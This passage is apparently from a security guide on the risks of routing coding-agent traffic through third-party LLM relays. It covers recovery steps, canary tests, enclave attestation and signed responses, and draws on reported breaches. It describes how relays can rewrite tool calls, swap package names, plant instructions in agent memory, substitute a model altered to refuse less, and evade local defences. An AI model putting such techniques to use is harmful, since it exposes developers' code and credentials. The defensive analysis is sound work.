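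A canary alert, an unfamiliar command in the log or a warning from a provider may be the first sign that someone has read or altered a session. The developer should then assume that the operator has everything the session could read. Research offers little help with recovery. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued, 14 repaired damage and only two supported recovery. Those counts depend partly on how the researchers sorted safeguards such as logging, but the main steps for responding can be inferred from what attackers have done.

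1. Replace every credential the session could read, including any that don't appear in its log. That means keys in files and environment variables as well as the harness's own sign-in token. The developer should cancel the old credentials, starting with the most powerful, and create the new ones on another computer so that the session can't read them too.
2. Stop the session and remove the endpoint from the harness's settings. If a project file set the address, she has to correct that file as well, or the next session may connect to the same place. She should save the logs and a copy of the virtual machine before she deletes anything.
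3. Check each account for unfamiliar users, keys and charges. The thieves in the Dragos study tried to add their own users and create new keys, which could have kept working after the owner replaced the stolen one.
4. Rebuild the working environment from a copy made before the session. Anthropic warns that planted instructions can survive in an agent's memory or in the files of standing instructions that it loads at the start of each session. Deleting the virtual machine doesn't remove them from a folder that the developer shared with it.
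5. Review or discard the code from the session, including any packages the agent added. She should restore damaged data from a backup that predates the session. If she has used the same relay for months, earlier code needs checking too.
6. Tell her employer and anyone whose information the session could have exposed. Her customers may need to watch for fraudulent invoices that quote their real details.

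## Can the endpoint itself be made trustworthy?

To keep her source code private, the developer needs an operator that won't misuse it or one that can't read it. She can take a shorter route, test the endpoint, or use cryptography to limit what the operator can do.

### Fewer companies on the route

The simplest step is to remove the router and buy access directly from the company that runs the model. Xie and colleagues note that the customer then gives up the router's conveniences. A single developer who uses one model loses little, but the team of twenty with four providers would have to manage eighty keys again.

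The official price is a bigger obstacle for someone who chose a relay to save money. Usage that costs her $10 a month at a 95% discount would cost $200 at the official price. Customers in mainland China can't officially buy access from OpenAI or Anthropic.

A developer who prefers an aggregator can pin hosts, which means naming the ones it may use and forbidding all others. Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, argues that OpenRouter's customers have to do this and vouch for each host themselves. By his count, OpenRouter offers models from more than 80 providers, which is more than anyone can realistically check, but checking one or two is feasible.

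Rašić is only partly right to describe the leaks that Dragos found as hosts breaking their promises rather than as a security breach. Attackers broke into three of the providers, and this can happen to an honest host too. Pinning also doesn't stop a named host from passing requests on, as Atlas Cloud and Novita did with MiniMax.

Pinning makes the service less reliable. If a host is unavailable 1% of the time, a developer who allows only that host loses about seven hours a month. If she allows two such hosts and they fail independently, both will be down at the same time for only about four minutes a month. Checking a second host is worth the effort for anyone who leaves an agent running overnight.

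A contract can require a provider to list its subcontractors, keep requests off other companies' servers and report a breach within a fixed time. This gives the customer a legal claim after a failure but doesn't prevent the failure. A large company may negotiate such terms, while a single developer usually has to accept the standard ones. A contract is also little use against an anonymous relay operator, because the customer wouldn't know whom to sue.

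Running an open-weight model on her own hardware removes the outside operator. The cheapest machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, or nearly three years of a $200 monthly subscription, before electricity. She also takes over the provider's job of securing the server.

Securing a self-hosted model server is easy to get wrong. The intruder at NEAR AI exploited SGLang, a free program for running models at home. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that NEAR AI had never set the password that protects the program's control functions. A developer can avoid most of this risk by letting her model server accept connections only from her own computer.

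She also needs to know that she has downloaded the right model. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* explains that an intruder replaced a model on the company's service with a copy modified to refuse far fewer requests. The copy was publicly available, so someone could also download it by mistake. Comparing the files' fingerprints with those the model's developer publishes would reveal the difference.

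A company that runs its own gateway must also protect the gateway's keys. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes attackers who used a leaked master key that nobody had cancelled. They stole GitHub tokens and published a malicious PyPI package that stole credentials and installed a backdoor.

### Testing an endpoint with canaries

A developer who can't find out who runs a relay can still test it by including canary credentials in her requests, which are fake credentials that alert her when someone uses them. An alert shows that somebody on the route has read her requests, but the absence of alerts is much weaker evidence that nobody has.

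Suppose that 10% of relays steal keys and that the test catches half of the thieves. After a clean result, the chance that her relay steals keys falls only from 10% to about 5%:

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 0.053.

The test would do worse against a relay that copies source code or sells its logs, because that operator may never try a key.

Tests can miss a dishonest host because many routes change from one request to the next. If a router sends 2% of its traffic to such a host, there is a 67% chance that 20 test requests will all go elsewhere. Tests can also miss problems that last only a short time. In the largest breach that Dragos found, the attackers copied requests only during a few short periods. The substitution at Prime Intellect lasted about 53 hours, so a weekly test could easily have missed it.

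Canaries also detect only reading, not tampering. To check for tampering, the developer would have to run an agent through the relay and examine each tool call. Even then, a router with a hidden trigger, like the two that Liu and colleagues found, might go undetected.

Testing works better for an aggregator such as OpenRouter than for one of its customers, because the aggregator can test every host repeatedly and remove any that fail. But a host that passes may still leak data the next day.

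### Three defences that run on the laptop

Liu and colleagues used their own research router to test three defences that a user can install without the provider's help. The first was a gate that blocks any tool call its policy doesn't allow. For the invoicing task, the policy might permit only the test command and edits inside the project folder. The gate would then block a command that contacted a stranger's server, even if the relay had written it.

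Xie and colleagues point out that an operator can get past a list that checks only web addresses by replacing the name of a software package with a similar one. A stricter policy would catch more but also interrupt more legitimate work.

The second defence was to screen responses for anything unusual. This could catch a command that looks nothing like the rest of the session, but it is less useful against a small change to an ordinary command. It may also flag a legitimate response that takes a new approach.

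The third was a log that programs can add to but not edit. It doesn't block anything, but if someone later discovers that a relay has been inserting a particular command, the developer can search the log to see whether she received it.

Xie and colleagues report that an attacker could evade all three in the tests. None of them verifies who wrote a response. If the relay changes a response to one the model could plausibly have given, a check on the laptop has to accept some altered responses or reject some unaltered ones.

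None of the three protects the data the harness sends, either. A screening program could remove recognisable keys from each request before it goes out, but it could not remove the source code.

### How a relay could prove what software it runs

Remote attestation lets a client check which program a remote machine is running before sending it anything. It relies on an enclave, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates so that even the operating system can't read or change its contents. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the program loaded into it, called a measurement, and signs a statement containing that measurement.

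Xie and colleagues used this in AEGIS, a router they published in June 2026. It is unrelated to the program of the same name by Yuan and colleagues, which checks tool calls on the user's side. The router's enclave does only three jobs: it ends the customer's encrypted connection, passes requests and responses on unchanged, and holds the list of permitted destinations. The operator's ordinary software still handles logins, billing and the choice of account with the provider.

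If the developer used such a router for the invoicing task, her session would go as follows.

1. The operator publishes the enclave program's source code. She or her coding agent reviews it, builds it and saves the resulting measurement, m*. Her software also confirms that a public log contains this release, which makes it hard for the operator to show different customers different versions.
2. A small program on her laptop, the sidecar, sends the enclave a new random number, n. The enclave returns a signed statement containing its measurement m, the number it received n′, and a fingerprint h of the certificate for the connection.
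3. The sidecar checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware, that debugging is off, and that m = m*, n′ = n and h = H(c), where c is the certificate of the connection she is actually using and H computes its fingerprint.
4. If every check passes, the sidecar sends the request. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

The random number stops the operator from reusing an old statement. The certificate check stops the operator from presenting a real enclave's statement while receiving the traffic on another machine. Customers could verify some earlier gateways with enclaves only after receiving a response, by which time a dishonest gateway would already have the request.

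The trusted part of the router has 851 lines of code, few enough for a person to read. Xie and colleagues count 1,236 lines by a broader measure, compared with 10,434 for the nearest open alternative, which also converts requests between formats inside its enclave.

To test whether coding agents could review the code, researchers planted ten violations of its security rules. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. The researchers planted the flaws one at a time in a small sample program, so an agent may do worse against an author who is trying to hide something.

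### What AEGIS blocked, and how much it slowed requests

Xie and colleagues tried four attacks on an ordinary router: rewriting a tool call, replacing a package name, making either change only after a trigger, and searching requests for secrets. All four succeeded there, but none worked on AEGIS, because they require readable text and the operator's software saw only encrypted text. This protection doesn't depend on detecting changes, so an attacker couldn't defeat it by making them subtler.

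The router added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay program added 3.7 milliseconds without an enclave, so the enclave accounts for about 2 milliseconds. Starting a session takes another 12 milliseconds.

Larger requests take longer, which matters for agents because their context grows as they work. The delay was 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for a four-megabyte request. At about four characters per token, a context of 200,000 tokens is roughly 0.8 megabytes, so even in a long coding session the delay would be only about a twentieth of a second per step, compared with the second or more that a model call usually takes.

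In tests with real providers, all 100 requests succeeded through each of OpenAI, OpenRouter and Gemini. These were short synthetic requests rather than long coding sessions, so the results are weak evidence of how well the router would work in everyday use.

The operator can still refuse to forward requests or cut a response short, although the harness can detect that the response is incomplete. The operator also keeps the usage records and could alter them to inflate bills, because AEGIS doesn't protect them.

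Even if an operator's router has no access to customers' conversations, the operator might be able to read them in its own account with the provider, depending on what the provider shows account holders. When Liu and colleagues leaked their own OpenAI key, they could see some of the sessions that strangers ran on it.

### The assumptions behind it

AEGIS assumes that the model provider is honest. The enclave can't verify an ordinary provider's software, so it checks only that it has connected to the right address. Any protection ends at that address, so if it belongs to OpenRouter, for instance, OpenRouter can read the request and choose the next host. Xie and colleagues suggest that enclaves could verify each other along a longer route, but their prototype doesn't do this.

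Prime Intellect's incident shows what the assumption leaves out. The intruder changed the model behind the company's own endpoint, so even a perfect router would have delivered the modified model's responses unaltered. On one set of 100 harmful prompts, refusals fell from 98 to 1, while the two capability tests showed no loss. Prime Intellect found no evidence that anyone had recorded customers' requests. It didn't report whether the modified model was also more likely to follow planted instructions, which would matter most to someone running an unattended agent.

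The second assumption is that the hardware is sound. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack that defeated enclave protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attacker must control the operating system's kernel and place a small device between a memory chip and the motherboard. The physical step takes about three minutes.

Few outsiders could do this in a guarded data centre, but a relay operator who owns the server could. AEGIS runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where the operator rents the machine and has no physical access to it, so the customer has to trust Amazon instead. An attestation from hardware in an unknown reseller's office deserves much less confidence than the same attestation from a large cloud company.

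Finally, AEGIS doesn't hide how long messages are or when they are sent. Xie and colleagues cite earlier research in which an eavesdropper used the sizes and timing of encrypted data to work out the length of each token and reconstruct text from an assistant's replies. They say the operator could do this even more easily, because it handles every connection and can use its own accounts to collect training examples. Xie and colleagues leave padding messages to a standard size, which would help, for future work.

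### The breach at Phala

Some companies run both the model and the router inside an enclave and market this as private or confidential inference. Phala's sales page, *Private Inference*, calls privacy "a property of the build, not a promise". If the customer can verify the whole system, she no longer has to trust the provider to be honest.

In November 2026, Phala reported an 18-day breach. According to Miller, the server involved was running in a developer bypass mode. The attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which lay outside the enclave's protection. Miller thinks a properly used enclave should have stopped the attack. He adds that an open-source developer had previously reported similar problems with Phala's live traffic passing through software in bypass mode.

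The breach is therefore only weak evidence against enclaves, but it is strong reason not to trust a server just because it is labelled as one. A customer who never checks the attestation can't tell a protected server from one with the protection off. Phala's page says its software makes this check on the customer's side, but the software confirms that the server is running an approved release only if the customer has specified which releases to accept.

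Many customers had no way to verify Phala's server before it received their requests. Their harnesses connected to OpenRouter, so only OpenRouter could have verified it. Miller reports that OpenRouter supplied most of Phala's traffic, between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day in the month to 11 November.

Miller says the three providers that OpenRouter removed were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. OpenRouter had not named them by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*. Enclave-based companies carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so one among the three looks disproportionate, but three is too small a sample to show that confidential services leak more often than others.

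### Other ways a confidential service can fail

NEAR AI was using an enclave, but Miller reports that the attacker could run code inside it by combining the unprotected control functions in SGLang with a second flaw in NEAR AI's own proxy. NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host machine but not from vulnerable software in the enclave.

An attestation check would have passed until the break-in, because the server was running the software NEAR AI had published. Publishing the code helped reviewers get close to the problem. A company called teemoon noted in August that the control functions needed no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them from outsiders. But it missed the two flaws the attacker used.

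Miller describes another case at Venice, a company that resells private inference. The key for encrypting the model's answer travelled outside the encrypted part of the request, where Venice's server could replace it. Anyone who controlled that server could have read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed this since March.

These cases make the small size of AEGIS's trusted code more important. A reviewer can read 851 lines closely, whereas a program that runs a large model depends on far more code. Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software behind these private services.

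The measurement may also leave out something that affects how the program behaves. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe, in the system that WhatsApp uses to process messages with AI. One problem was that the enclave loaded settings after the hardware had measured it. An insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those settings to load malicious code, and the measurement would still have looked correct. The audit led to fixes.

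Phala had an earlier incident with its settings and management systems. Its *Security incident notice* (2026) says that on 1 June the company fixed a flaw that had let an attacker add a script to some customers' confidential machines. The script may have read secrets from environment variables after the machines decrypted them. Phala told the affected customers to replace the machines and the secrets.

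The program that checks an attestation can be faulty too. Phala's *dstack security update attestation pipeline hardening* (2026) describes a critical gap in a library that customers use to check attestations. The library didn't require a check on the identity of the component that signs them. Phala fixed the gap by February, but customers who run their own copy of the library had to install the update themselves.

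Larger companies may soon offer something similar. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier published papers on the subject. If they offer it for their main models, developers could get enclave protection without switching to open-weight models.

### Responses that the provider signs

The other proposal, signed responses, would leave the router as it is. *AEX* (2026), by Guan, has the provider sign the request and response together. In simplified form, the signature is

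s = Signₖ(H(q) ‖ H(r)),

where q is the request, r is the response, k is the provider's secret key, H computes a fingerprint and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If the relay has changed either the request or the response, the harness's check fails.

The signature has to cover the request as well as the response. Otherwise, the relay could deliver a genuine signed response from a different conversation. For example, if another customer had asked the model for a command to delete a folder of old invoices, the relay could send that command to our developer and the signature would still be valid.

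The harness also has to refuse unsigned responses, or a relay could remove the signature. This requirement would cause trouble for honest routers, many of which convert requests and responses between formats. To address this, *AEX* lets trusted intermediaries sign a record of each change they make. The user then has to decide which intermediaries to trust.

Agents often receive a response piece by piece, and Xie and colleagues warn that a harness may act on an early tool call before the final signature arrives. *AEX* includes a chain of fingerprints for streamed responses, but the harness would still have to wait for a check to pass before running anything.

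Guan states that a signature doesn't prove that an answer is true, that the provider added no hidden instructions, or that a particular model produced it. If Prime Intellect's service had signed its responses automatically, it would probably have signed those from the substituted model too. Signatures also don't protect privacy, since the relay can still read and copy the whole conversation.

The following table compares the options, assuming that each works as its designers intend.

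| Route | Can a router read the context? | Can a router change a tool call unnoticed? | How could the customer detect a swapped model at the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary router | Yes | Yes | Only by testing the answers |
| Ordinary router with signed responses | Yes | No | Only by testing the answers |
| AEGIS router | No, but its operator sees message lengths and timing | No | Only by testing the answers |
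| Direct access | There is no router | There is no router | Only by testing the answers |
| Model in an enclave that the customer checks | No, if the encryption reaches the enclave | No | From the attestation, if it covers the model's files |

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that no provider enforced this kind of integrity. Two months later, Xie and colleagues still listed signed responses as something providers would have to choose to support. Phala advertises signed receipts, but they come from its own gateway, so they don't prove what a separate model developer sent.

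Model developers have mixed incentives to provide signatures. Signatures would help companies that use legitimate gateways, including some of the developers' largest customers. They would also make unauthorised relays safer to use, which a developer that forbids reselling may not want. AEGIS avoids this problem because it needs no help from the provider, but the relay's operator has to adopt it, and an operator who profits from substituting models or selling logs won't.

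Signatures would be particularly useful after an accident. If the developer found a deletion command in her log with a valid signature that covered her request, she could rule out tampering by the relay. The model might still have made a mistake or followed planted text, or something might have gone wrong at the provider.
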